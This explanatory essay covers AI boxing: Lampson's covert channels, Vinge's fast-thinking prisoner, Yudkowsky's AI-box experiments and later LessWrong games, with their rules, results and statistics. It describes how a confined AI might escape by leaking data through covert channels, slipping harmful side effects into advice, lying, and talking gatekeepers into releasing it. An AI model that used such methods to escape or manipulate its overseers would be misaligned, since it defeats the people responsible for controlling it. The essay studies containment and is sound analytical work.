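# Boxing advanced AI: early confinement proposals, the AI-box experiments, and what developers later did

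## What it means to box an AI, and the argument before 2002

AI boxing is the practice of running an artificial intelligence so that it can affect the world only through channels its operators choose. Writers also call it confinement or containment. The idea arose from a worry about superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. If nobody can be sure what such a system would do when free to act, perhaps people could confine it and still benefit from its work.

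The simplest box is a computer in a locked room, with no network cable, no radio, and one text terminal where one person types questions and reads the replies. The lack of a network connection is called an air gap. The person at the terminal is a gatekeeper if they can also release the machine, for instance by plugging in a cable or carrying a copy of the program out on a disk. A machine that is only allowed to answer questions is called an oracle. The terminal's bandwidth, which is the number of bits of information it can carry, limits how much can get out. A page of 2,000 characters carries at most about 16,000 bits at eight bits per character, while a lamp that can only signal yes or no carries one bit per answer.

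A sandbox is roughly a software version of the locked room. The program runs on a computer that may have a network connection and other people's files, but the operating system blocks the program's access to most of them. An air gap fails when somebody carries or connects something across it, while a sandbox can also fail because of an unnoticed programming error.

Arguments about boxing often conflate three questions: whether developers would try to confine such a system, whether the confinement would hold, and whether a confined system would still be worth having. The answers can differ. Filling the locked room with concrete, terminal included, would confine the system about as well as anything can, but would also make it useless. A good design might hold and be useful, and developers might still not use it because it slows them down or because they do not believe their own system is dangerous.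 The answers also affect one another. Each channel that makes the machine more useful must also be guarded, and the less useful a boxed machine is, the less reason there is to box it rather than run it in the open.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer security researchers were asking a version of the second question by the early 1970s. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it can pass information to nobody except its caller. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had in mind a customer who wants to process confidential data with a commercial service, a program that belongs to somebody else. The customer can already stop the service from reading files it should not see, but the service may still do its job badly or leak the customer's data to its owner. The customer can use wrong outputs as evidence to claim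 compensation for bad work, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The service can keep the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. One of the less obvious leaks is the bill, which the owner has to receive. The service can encode information in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

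Programs can also communicate through file locks. Many systems prevent a program from opening a file that another program is writing, so a program can detect whether a file is already open by trying to open it. An open file can stand for 1 and a closed file for 0. Lampson showed how to send a stream of bits this way with three files, without passing any data through their contents. The sender opens or closes the first file to represent a bit, then opens the second to signal that the bit is ready. The receiver detects the signal, copies the bit, and opens the third file to acknowledge it. Both programs then close their signal files and start on the next bit.

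The last leak on the list needs no files. The service varies its load on the machine, and another program running at the same time detects the changes in the system's speed. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but with a suitable code it carries the message reliably as long as the effect is not zero. Lampson called channels of this kind, which nobody designed to carry information, covert channels.

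Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. A program that follows this rule and cannot call any other program is confined. Lampson thought such total isolation quite impractical, since even reading from a disk involves the supervisor, the core of the operating system. So he allowed a trusted supervisor and added a principle he named masking, under which the caller determines everything that the program puts into its permitted and covert channels. For example, the caller works out the bill in advance from published prices, and the supervisor slows the program down or generates pointless disk activity so that the program's effect on the system matches what the caller specified. This may use a lot of computing resources. A caller willing to accept some leakage can instead limit how many bits the covert channels carry.

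### When the program itself looks for a way out

Lampson's service is a fixed piece of code whose owner decided beforehand how it would smuggle data out, and who waits outside with the matching decoder. A superintelligent program would not need a plan made in advance, because it could work out a method while it ran and try a different one if the first failed. This makes it even harder for the defender to list and block every channel, which was already the weakest part of Lampson's approach. He conceded that there is unlikely to be a rigorous way of finding every channel in any system of even moderate complexity, and his own list contained only those he had been able to think of. Such a list is a fair standard against another programmer, but a superintelligent program can, by definition, think of more than the person who wrote it.

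The caller's position changes even more. In Lampson's problem, the caller is the customer, the only party to whom the service may send information freely. In the locked room, the caller is the gatekeeper, who can release the machine. Masking doesn't help here, because while a customer can compute a bill in advance, an operator who could compute the machine's answers in advance wouldn't need the machine. The machine therefore controls the content of its answers, which it sends through a channel the operators opened on purpose.

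So the injury that Lampson set aside, a service that does not perform as advertised, becomes the main danger. He saw no general technical solution to it short of certifying the program, but he could at least expect the customer to have the wrong outputs as evidence afterwards. An operator who asks a superintelligence to design a drug or a circuit may not be able to tell a bad design from a good one until somebody has built it.

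Some of the old measures still apply. Wiping the program's memory between questions would stop it from continuing what it began during an earlier one, and a bandwidth limit restricts how much it can send, whether or not anyone has guessed its purpose. Both measures make the machine less useful, which mattered less when the confined program only had to process a customer's records.

### Drexler's proposal

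Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, the building of devices at molecular scale, made an early case for boxing superhuman machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described the proposal to argue against it, citing Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986). According to Vinge, Drexler accepted that superhuman intelligences were coming soon and threatened the human status quo, but held that people could confine them physically or with rules, and could examine and safely use their results.

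Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, called Drexler's plan I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". Good had written in 1965 that the first machine to surpass any person in every intellectual activity would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good relied on the machine for safety, whereas Drexler's plan relied on people to build the enclosure and check what came out before acting on it.

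Rules and physical confinement are very different safeguards. Lampson had noted that confinement is a constraint others impose on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself. Physical confinement in this sense works the same way whatever the machine is like inside. Rules are part of the machine, and they protect people only if the builders got them right. Examining the machine's results is a third safeguard, and an important one, because it would let people take something useful out of the box. Vinge's summary is one sentence long and comes from an opponent, and it does not specify who would examine the results or whether they would have to understand a result before using it.

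*Engines of Creation* also outlined a box for a different hazard. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, from the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation Drexler co-founded, describes it as a "sealed assembler lab" in which a researcher could build anything without committee approval. The proposal relies on the lab's small scale for safety. A few cubic microns would be enough for a large laboratory, since each has room for millions of components. A wall one centimetre thick would be 10,000 times as thick as a one-micron device is wide, equivalent to a wall many kilometres thick for a person. A spark of static electricity could incinerate the device.

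This is a good argument about physical objects, and it shows why physical confinement could look so promising to someone who came to the subject from nanotechnology. It does not apply to a machine whose dangerous output is text, because text gets out through the terminal however thick the walls are.

### Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner

Vinge wrote his essay for a March 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring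 freedom.

At this ratio, one day for the masters is a million days, or about 2,700 years, for the prisoner. An hour for the masters gives the prisoner 114 years to think, and a minute gives nearly two. Vinge allowed a "period of years" for the escape, and ten years of planning would last a little over five minutes for the masters.

A slightly changed version of the essay, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, has the prisoner find "a way to escape" instead of giving advice. The first wording makes the better argument because it identifies how the prisoner gets out. The masters act on a suggestion that looks good to them but has a side effect they failed to see, and they may never learn that they were deciding whether to release the prisoner. This method attacks Drexler's examination of results, the safeguard that stronger confinement cannot replace. The argument does not involve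 Lampson's covert channels, and Vinge does not list Lampson's paper among his sources.

Vinge responded separately to the idea of building rules into the machine, like the laws that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous models. Vinge used both this argument and his prisoner example to support the claim that confinement is impractical, but someone could accept either and reject the other. The prisoner example is about whether confinement would work, while the argument about rules is about usefulness and what developers would choose to do.

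Vinge's analogy depends on the assumption that a confined machine would want to leave. His thought experiment asks readers to imagine themselves confined to a house, where they would want to leave, so he never has to argue for that assumption. It might be reasonable to assume the same of a machine, at least when designing a box, since people have little need to box a machine that is content to stay. But the thought experiment is not evidence that a machine would want to leave.

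The prisoner also starts out understanding doors, people, and the sort of advice people tend to take. A machine would have to learn this from whatever data its operators had given it, and thinking faster would not give it more data. Suppose an operator sends one message a minute through an eight-hour shift. The machine has about 900 years to think, but it receives only 480 messages, one every two years or so. It can draft each reply with great care, but it has to wait for the operator to respond before it can learn how a person reacts.

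Vinge himself doubted that speed mattered most. He called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weak superhumanity" and thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, three weeks being some 57,000 years inside. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, and he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. If speed alone does not produce new insight, the fast prisoner may spend millennia without finding a way to get free. A machine with the stronger kind of superiority would be harder to confine than the prisoner. Vinge believed machines would have that superiority, so he could treat the prisoner as the easy case.

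The masters in the story leave the prisoner running day and night with an intact memory. Real operators control the power supply, and could run the machine for one second per question and then erase its memory. At the same millionfold speed, it would have eleven and a half days to think about each answer. That is still plenty for a clever prisoner, but it is far less than the 2,700 years in the story, and the difference comes entirely from the operators' decisions. Vinge did not consider such measures, so "intrinsically" is too strong a word for what he showed.

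Boxing also assumes a single machine in a single place. Of the four routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge listed, only the stand-alone computer would fit in a locked room. The others were large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He added that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers, who would believe they were just adjusting some parameters. In that case, a box would help only if it was in place before anyone saw a need for it.

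Vinge's argument depends mostly on the masters taking the prisoner's advice. If they never act on it, the prisoner stays inside, but they gain nothing by keeping it. Acting only on advice they fully understand would be safer, but they read at human speed, so most of those 2,700 years of thought per day would be wasted. Vinge was surely right that the pressure to act on good advice would be strong, because advice is the reason for having the prisoner. It is harder to settle by reasoning alone whether a careful person, warned that the prisoner is looking for a way out, would still miss the catch in its advice, and Vinge gave no example of such advice.

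## The 2002 AI-box experiments: rules, results and secrecy

Vinge's prisoner gets free because its masters follow its advice without seeing where it leads. People who expected superhuman AI also argued about a more direct escape, in which the machine asks to be released and the gatekeeper knowingly agrees. By October 2000 this argument had reached Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical future technology. In *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, Dan found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up for good while it begged for a little supervised use of a web browser. Its keepers could cut off all communication, but Dan thought the machine would then be "a giant space heater" that they might as well switch off.

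### From an argument to a bet

Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, presented the dispute as a dialogue in a message to the same list on 6 July 2002. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his dialogue, one person proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that this might hold an AI less intelligent than people, but that a transhuman AI would talk the programmers into releasing it, however secure the hardware. The proposer can't imagine what even a transhuman AI could say to persuade them, and points out that a person can always say no. The sceptic then offers to play the AI in a private chat lasting at least two hours, and to pay the proposer $10 if the proposer has not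 released it by the end.

The proposer's two claims don't fit together well. The original plan keeps the AI sealed until the programmers are convinced it is safe. But the AI can influence their judgment through its one remaining channel, so a dangerous AI that argues well could convince them as easily as a safe one could. Someone who promises to say no whatever the AI types has switched to a stricter plan. Yudkowsky's bet tests whether a person can keep to that plan.

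The next day, a list member called Michael Wiik wrote that the whole idea was ridiculous and asked what it would prove. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that various people had been telling him they would keep an AI boxed until it convinced them that it was Friendly, his word for an AI that is safe for humanity. When he objected that the AI could influence the people around it however good the physical and digital security was, they said they couldn't imagine being convinced against their will. He meant the experiment to show that they could be.

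A human can reasonably stand in for the machine for that purpose. If an ordinary person can persuade someone who thought it impossible to let them out, a superintelligence presumably can too. But a person's failure to talk their way out shows very little about a machine that argues far better than any person. A win for Yudkowsky would therefore support his position much more than a loss would support his opponents' position.

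### The games against Russell and McFadzean

Yudkowsky played the first game in March 2002 against Nathan Russell, with $10 at stake, and the second in July against David McFadzean, for $20. Both gatekeepers released him. His 6 July message linked to seven other messages about the games in the archive of another mailing list, SL4, four about the first game and three about the second.

If the gatekeeper did not release the AI, the AI party paid the gatekeeper $10 or $20, which Yudkowsky called a handicap. A gatekeeper who released the AI lost only the chance to collect this money.

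Yudkowsky recalled in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, a blog post he had published by October 2008, that McFadzean, his second opponent, remembered the first release but did not regard it as proof and still thought that nothing could convince him. Yudkowsky asked whether he believed that even a transhuman AI would fail. McFadzean thought seriously about this and said he could not imagine anything such an AI could say that would work. Yudkowsky agreed to the bet only after hearing this.

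The second game also ran well past its two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky told Hal Finney, another member of the Extropians list, that it lasted around four hours. He explained that the gatekeeper only has to listen for two hours, after which the AI party can continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing. McFadzean could therefore have stopped after two hours, kept the AI in the box and collected $20. He kept talking for about two more hours, so Yudkowsky had evidently persuaded him to stay before he agreed to release the AI.

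Finney was impressed, but he wondered how committed the two gatekeepers had really been. They had said they were firm, but he wanted to know what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He suggested holding a public conversation with each gatekeeper beforehand, where other people could ask such questions and offer reasons to hold firm, so that a later change of mind would be more impressive. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point, promised to suggest it the next time, and added it to his web page about the experiment. Such a conversation would have given outsiders some evidence about the gatekeeper without revealing any of the game.

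### What the rules allow and forbid

Before the two games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. After the July game, Yudkowsky wrote a much longer protocol to guide future players. He wrote that he had voluntarily followed the AI party's half of it in both games, and that he wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's half. Russell and McFadzean therefore never agreed to most of the rules that people now associate with the experiment.

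Several rules limit the AI party. The fictional machine may promise the gatekeeper anything, but the person playing it may not offer real money, get somebody else to offer it, or hire thugs to threaten the gatekeeper. With $10 at stake, an offer of $100 would end the game quickly without testing the power of argument. The rule also removes an advantage that a real superintelligence might have. A machine that had designed a working drug could offer a real cure to a gatekeeper with a sick child, while a human player can only offer a pretend one.

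For the AI party to win, the gatekeeper must also really decide to release the AI. Getting the gatekeeper to type "You are out" in answer to some other question doesn't count. Giving the gatekeeper a Trojan horse that a real AI could use to free itself doesn't count either. Yudkowsky's examples include the gatekeeper accepting a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, or granting "input-only access" to the internet, where the AI can only send requests to fetch web pages. Such access still lets data out, because whoever runs the receiving computer can read the address the AI wrote in each request. Lampson's service similarly smuggled data out through the amount on a bill.

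Vinge's prisoner would lose under this rule, since its masters never decide to free it. The game therefore doesn't test whether a careful person would notice the catch in a piece of helpful advice. A gatekeeper can also win after doing something that would have let a real machine escape, so even a long run of gatekeeper victories would not show that a box is safe. Yudkowsky had a narrower aim, and wrote the AI party's rules to match the very strong claim he was defending, that a transhuman mind can "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

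Yudkowsky wrote the gatekeeper's rules to fit the opposing claim that even a real transhuman AI could not persuade someone whose mind is made up. Anyone who says this has to be willing to hear the persuasion, so the gatekeeper must talk to the AI for the agreed minimum time. The gatekeeper may not turn away from the screen and listen to classical music for two hours. Until the minimum time is up, the gatekeeper also may not have the AI's hardware destroyed as soon as it argues for its freedom. The AI party cannot lose before then unless it concedes.

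Real operators have more freedom, because they can switch a machine off at its first plea. But the rule is more realistic than it looks, since people who run a boxed AI for its answers have to read them, and they can't be sure in advance which sentences will be pleas.

The gatekeeper also may not stall by demanding something that a human player cannot supply. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI party can say "here's a cure", and both players then treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think it over, the AI party can announce that a week has passed. Without this rule, any gatekeeper could win by setting a task that is easy for a superintelligence and impossible for the person imitating one. The drawback is that the gatekeeper gets the week only in the story. Over a real week, the gatekeeper could sleep, have second thoughts and talk to other people, which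 might help them resist an argument that seemed strong at the time.

A single gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI and the recognised right to do so. Yudkowsky noted that a real AI might get out by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone, but that would be a failure of site security. The gatekeeper may ask the AI to answer objections from imaginary friends, but may not consult real friends or insist that the AI talk to a committee.

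This simplifies the question, but it removes the obvious precaution of requiring two people to release the AI. Yudkowsky listed variants that would restore it. In one, the AI has to convince a whole committee, or a majority of it. In another, each member is physically able to free the AI but has the right to do so only together with the others, and the AI can talk secretly to any of them, who may then report the conversation truthfully or falsely. He thought such games would need far more time than he had, and left them to anyone who wanted to try.

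The rule that helps the AI party most lets it decide the result of every test in the story. A gatekeeper cannot announce that the cancer cure has killed all the patients, or that the programmers built the machine to be hostile, unless the AI party has said so. If the gatekeeper asks to inspect the source code, the AI party describes what the inspection finds, on the assumption that the machine is advanced enough to rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts. Some rule of this kind is necessary, since a gatekeeper who could invent test results could invent a decisive one. But it leaves the game without a working version of Drexler's examination of results, because the gatekeeper cannot check the AI's claims independently.

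In return, the gatekeeper may ignore all of it. Yudkowsky's example of a permitted reply is "I don't care how you were built, I'm not letting you out." The gatekeeper can resist with logic or illogic, refuse to be convinced, or drop out of character, as long as the conversation continues for the minimum time. Refusing was so easy that this is the main reason the two releases are surprising. A Something Awful forum user quoted by Yudkowsky thought he could win by typing "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. Reading other pages would break the rule about staying engaged, but a gatekeeper who listened to everything and answered "No" each time would be within the rules and would collect the money.

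The AI party is free of the usual ethical limits on persuasion. It may lie, and the gatekeeper cannot know whether it is playing an honest machine. Even if the player telephones outside the game and swears that the AI is being honest, the call may be another tactic. If something serious happens in real life and the two people need to trust each other, the AI party can concede.

Wiik had asked what would stop the AI party from lying about the protocol itself. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has the final say on what the protocol permits and must be the one to announce the release publicly. He recommended that the players publish their agreement and the stake in advance, and that the gatekeeper digitally sign the announcement where possible. The AI party can still try to talk the gatekeeper into a lenient reading of the rules, but Yudkowsky argued that the gatekeeper's consent to this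 "shows something in itself". These arrangements protect the gatekeeper against a cheating opponent but do less for outsiders, who have to trust that both players kept to the spirit of the rules in a conversation nobody else saw.

Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, considered running the scenario with his gaming group, but worried that it might be too easy, since his players had just accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation. Yudkowsky was interested, but asked him to report any such session as role-playing. Role-players want both sides to have a fair chance of winning, and would probably want to let the AI out through a Trojan horse. The experiment did not need to be fair, since finding that the AI party had no chance would also have answered the question.

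### Why nobody published the conversations

Under the protocol, neither player may reveal anything about the game except who won, unless both agree. On the Extropians list, a member using the name Zero Powers asked whether people could read the two conversations. Yudkowsky said no, and that the secrecy was part of the point. He did not want everyone to read the transcript and conclude, "I wouldn't have been convinced by that." People who do not know what happened to the gatekeeper find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them.

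This worry is reasonable. An argument built over four hours and constantly adjusted to one listener would probably look weak to somebody skimming it with no decision to make, and readers could easily overestimate how firm they would have been. But some of them might be right that the argument would have failed on them, and the secrecy rule prevents them from finding out. It also keeps the method from anyone who wants to design a better box. A designer might choose different training for gatekeepers if one gave in to a moral appeal than if one was worn down by fatigue, and the announced result does not show which happened.

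The rule is also meant to let both players go further than they otherwise would. Yudkowsky wrote on his page that neither side need worry about embarrassment afterwards, whether over the AI party's trickery or the gatekeeper's obstinacy. This is probably important in a game that removes the usual limits on persuasion, since a player who expected an audience might hold back the most personal or unpleasant arguments. Publishing the transcripts would probably have changed the games as well as how people judged them.

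Yudkowsky gave Zero Powers another reason for the secrecy: he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives complete control of a computer. The phrase sounds like a joke. He did not claim anywhere else to have a method that works on everybody, and his later losses are evidence that he had none.

He wrote on his page that, although he sometimes called the AI box an experiment or a simulation, the results were "strictly anecdotal evidence", and he left readers to decide whether that is better than none. The description is fair, because two people reported that they had changed their minds and outsiders had no record from which to work out why. Even so, an anecdote can count against a claim as absolute as "there is no chance I could be persuaded", which was the claim he had set out to challenge.

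### Three more games, for thousands of dollars

Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who really advocated boxing to contain transhuman AI and who said they could not imagine how even such an AI would persuade them. This suited the purpose of the game, because players who already expected they might release the AI would not be proved wrong by doing so. The policy also kept the number of games small. Colin Hales, for one, declined Yudkowsky's $20 on the Extropians list, partly because he thought an AI able to argue its way out would never have been in a box.

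He dropped the policy when people began to offer much more money. According to *Shut up and do the impossible!*, they made offers such as $5,000 if he could convince them to let him out. They were curious and did not seem sincerely convinced that a transhuman AI would fail, but the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford to lose it, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. His page still lists only the two games of 2002 because he never got round to adding the others. In all, he played the AI five times, and three gatekeepers released him.

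In 2002, Russell and McFadzean would have received a little money for holding firm, whereas a gatekeeper who promises $5,000 for a successful persuasion has to pay it on giving in. This is closer to the position of a real gatekeeper, for whom releasing the machine may have very bad consequences. The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's first high-stakes game also released him, which counts against the simple view that his method worked only when gatekeepers had little money at stake. The two sets of games also differed in the gatekeepers' beliefs and reasons for playing, and five games are far too few to separate these influences from the effect of the stakes.

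Yudkowsky, who played the AI, stopped after his second loss because, he wrote, "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose." He had made a desperate effort and failed anyway, and it wrecked him for that day and the next. He had not settled on five games in advance, and the tally might have been different if he had stopped one game earlier or kept playing.

Yudkowsky later gave his only hint about his method on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, after readers voted a topic called "Ask Eliezer Yudkowsky" onto the front page. "There's no super-clever special trick to it," he wrote. "I just did it the hard way." In the blog post he added that he had not bribed the other player or otherwise violated the spirit of the experiment. He also rejected two popular guesses, that he had threatened to destroy the world once he got out, or that he had offered the gatekeeper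 a trillion dollars in the role-play. He thought neither would work because the gatekeeper would probably just keep saying no.

Yudkowsky did explain why the task had never seemed impossible to him. When people can't think of any argument that would convince them of something, he wrote, their brain has searched for a path and not yet found one, which does not mean that none exists. He was right that failing to imagine such an argument is weak evidence that there is none, particularly when the other side has hours to look for one and can see how the gatekeeper responds to each attempt. But this does not show that such an argument exists for every gatekeeper. It may be that no argument would have moved the two who held out, or Yudkowsky may have run out of time and patience before he found the right one.

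## Later AI-box games and what they can prove

Yudkowsky's three wins might have reflected an unusual talent for persuasion. Other people could test this by playing the AI themselves, and some started almost at once. In July 2002, the month of the McFadzean game, Justin Corwin announced a series of his own games on the SL4 list.

Most of Corwin's gatekeepers seem to have released the AI. Eleven years later, in the comments on Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), one reader recalled a series in which all but one did, and another replied with a link to the SL4 message. The exception was a fundamentalist Christian who considered AI research immoral and at some point refused to discuss the matter further. The AI party had played several types of machine, some of them completely honest, and the unfriendly ones got out faster on average. If that is right,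 the gatekeepers' willingness to release an AI did not indicate that it was safe. But the reader warned that their memory was "extremely fallible" and gave no number of games, so the series cannot be used to estimate how often gatekeepers give in.

### Games on LessWrong, 2013 to 2024

Tuxedage was a user of LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging. He first played the AI in January 2013, against a gatekeeper called Leotal, who held out for six hours. Tuxedage found losing so unpleasant that he said he would never play again. He also came away convinced that winning was "ridiculously easy", and by early September he had played two more games, partly to back this up.

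In one game, Tuxedage was the gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider, who believed an AI could easily get out and wanted to test this. Halfway through, Tuxedage wondered whether he could win by persuasion instead of waiting for time to run out. After 80 minutes, he had talked Fjoelsvider into staying in the box and conceding.

In the other game, Tuxedage played the AI against SoundLogic, who had won every game he had played as a gatekeeper. SoundLogic paid $20 to play and another $40 when he lost. Beforehand, he had put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 1%, or 10% given the stories about earlier games. Tuxedage had spent hours studying SoundLogic's beliefs and personality and preparing logical and emotional appeals. He had also changed the rules so that the gatekeeper had to consider and answer what the AI wrote, and could not type "k" after every message or chat with other people during the game.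 SoundLogic released him. Leotal read the log and confirmed that Tuxedage had reported the outcome truthfully and followed the rules.

A reader asked SoundLogic whether he stood by his decision to let the AI out. He wasn't sure at first, and said he would be more interested in how he felt in a week. Later, after a fair bit of thought, he wrote that he did not. He said the state of mind that led to the release had lasted quite a while, so he didn't consider it purely a momentary lapse. He thought Tuxedage had perhaps put him in a phase of wanting to let the AI out.

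After this win, Tuxedage received more challenges than he wanted, so he accepted the two highest bidders. Each paid $300 to play, with $750 at stake if Tuxedage won. One of them, Alexei, had written that it was "not that hard to say no". Before the game, he began to worry that the AI party could win too easily by inventing facts, such as that the machine's builders had taken extraordinary care over safety, so the players agreed that the gatekeeper would decide what was true in the story. Alexei kept the AI in for two and a half hours, though he wrote that he had come close to losing a couple of times. He then had to leave for an appointment, and Tuxedage suspected that he himself would have won with more time.

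The other bidder, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours under Tuxedage's usual rules. Tuxedage later beat a second anonymous gatekeeper and gave his record as three wins and three losses. That record is correct only if it includes the game he won as gatekeeper. As the AI, he won two games out of five.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a game against a housemate called Ra. Datawitch already believed that a real superintelligence could get out, but could not imagine losing to somebody of roughly equal ability. The two played by text from separate rooms, with no money at stake and no public registration in advance, although Datawitch told a few friends about the game. Datawitch hadn't prepared much but played to win, and released Ra after about four hours.

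| Date | AI party | Gatekeeper | Length, stakes and rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2008 | Yudkowsky | Five people | Two games for $10 or $20, three for much larger sums | Three released him, two did not |
| 2002 | Corwin | Several people | Known from a reader's memory | All but one released him |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | About six hours | Not released |
| By September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | 80 minutes, Yudkowsky's rules | AI party conceded |
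| By September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 on release; gatekeeper must answer | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | 2.5 hours; $300 to play, $750 on release; gatekeeper decides facts | Not released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Five hours; same stakes; gatekeeper must answer | Not released |
| Later | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not announced | Released |
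| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | About four hours, no stakes | Released |

Without Corwin's series, the table shows six releases in twelve games. It includes only games that somebody thought worth writing about, so it doesn't show that a gatekeeper has an even chance of holding out. One reader of Datawitch's post had won as a gatekeeper and suspected that other people also fail to report wins they regard as predictable. Another mentioned an easy win against a friend in about 2015. SoundLogic's earlier wins aren't in the table either. Ten more unreported gatekeeper wins would lower the release rate from 50% to 27%. Releases can also go unreported. Tuxedage had believed that only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI, but readers told him he was wrong.

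The players were also self-selected, in different ways. Yudkowsky began with people who were sure that not even a transhuman AI could persuade them, while Tuxedage sold places to people who mostly thought a real one could. Anyone who pays $300 to play is probably curious about the arguments and may listen more closely than a bored security guard would. The games also do not all measure the same thing. Alexei could reject any fact that the AI party invented, SoundLogic could not, and Datawitch lived with the person playing the AI. Alexei thought he would have lost under the original rules.

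### What a handful of games can establish

Yudkowsky at least played the AI in all five of his games. If each game had the same chance of ending in release and no game affected another, three releases in five suggest a chance of 60%, but many other values fit the result. If the true chance were 14.7%, three or more releases would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 94.7%, three or fewer would be equally rare. The range between those values, about 15% to 95%, is the exact 95% confidence interval. Yudkowsky's results are therefore compatible with a persuader who usually fails and with one who nearly always succeeds. Tuxedage's two wins in five give an interval of about 5% to 85%, so the results don't establish which of them was the better persuader.

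This calculation assumes that Yudkowsky planned to play exactly five games, which he did not. If he had planned to stop at his second loss, the same results would give an interval of about 19% to 95%. The difference is small compared with the width of either interval. A larger problem is that the calculation assumes all five gatekeepers were equally easy to persuade.

The claim "no one could persuade me" is much easier to test, because a single sincere release refutes it. If a gatekeeper instead puts the chance of being persuaded at 1%, a single loss makes that estimate doubtful but cannot refute it.

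One gatekeeper's decision to release the AI supports Yudkowsky's warning to people who feel safe because they cannot imagine a persuasive argument, though it does not prove that another gatekeeper would give in. SoundLogic lost despite being unable to imagine such an argument. Alexei had reasoned the same way and won, but still concluded that it was "a terrible method of estimating how likely I am to be persuaded".

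More games of the same sort would narrow the interval, but only for human persuaders. If people played the AI a hundred times and never got out, the exact interval would put their chance of success below about 4% per game. A superintelligence could still succeed every time, because the games would not have tested its arguments. Human successes are better evidence about machines, since the human success rate is a minimum for a machine playing under the same conditions. How useful that minimum is depends on whether real operators would reproduce the conditions of the game, which is what most objections to the experiment are about.

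### Secrecy and whether the releases were sincere

Without a transcript, outsiders cannot tell whether a release was sincere or staged. In Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment*, on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, a scientist pointed out that the two players might have agreed to pretend, or might be one person with two accounts. Another participant, Arenamontanus, replied that he knew some of the people involved and found them very sincere, but admitted that readers would then have to judge his own credibility. Yudkowsky's two later losses also count against staging, since someone faking results to prove his point would be unlikely to include losses.

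Players could be honest and still release the AI for a reason that would not apply to a real machine. In *AI in a box* (2011), Arepo passed on a friend's guess that Yudkowsky had stepped out of the role-play and told gatekeepers that a reported release would make people more wary of AI, so anybody worried about AI ought to release him. DanielLC replied that this would have been a strange way to test whether a box holds, and that Yudkowsky was known to be very averse to lying. The reply makes the guess unlikely but does not rule it out. A gatekeeper might also have thought of the same argument unprompted.

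A LessWrong critic raised the possibility in *about the ai box experiment* that the person playing the AI could threaten the gatekeeper's family or reputation in real life, and that most people would rather lose a few dollars than take that risk. Yudkowsky's protocol forbids such threats, but readers have to trust that the players obeyed.

A game's result is easier to trust if a third party has read the log. Leotal read the log of the SoundLogic game, and Alexei read that of the five-hour game with the anonymous gatekeeper. Both had been Tuxedage's opponents, and he called Leotal only a "sorta independent authority". A reader of Datawitch's post suggested a better arrangement, in which a trusted outsider reads the log and answers a few specific questions, such as whether the AI party offered a real bribe and whether the gatekeeper gave in to draw attention to AI safety. The answers would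 remove the most damaging doubts without publishing an intimate conversation. One of the two players in that game thought the conversation would have been different without privacy.

Arepo also objected that secrecy wastes useful information. If only a few methods of persuasion work, people should share them so that gatekeepers can prepare, and if many work, revealing some would prove the point and still leave others to use. DanielLC answered that people would prepare for the published methods and feel safe from those nobody had thought of. Tuxedage's later games support Arepo. Tuxedage had described his general approach in his posts, and the anonymous gatekeeper used these descriptions to prepare. The gatekeeper recognised what Tuxedage was doing just in time, and thought there was a large chance they would have given in without the warning. One player's impression is weak evidence, but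 it suggests that even a vague description can help a gatekeeper, at least against another person.

### Public interviews and private stakes

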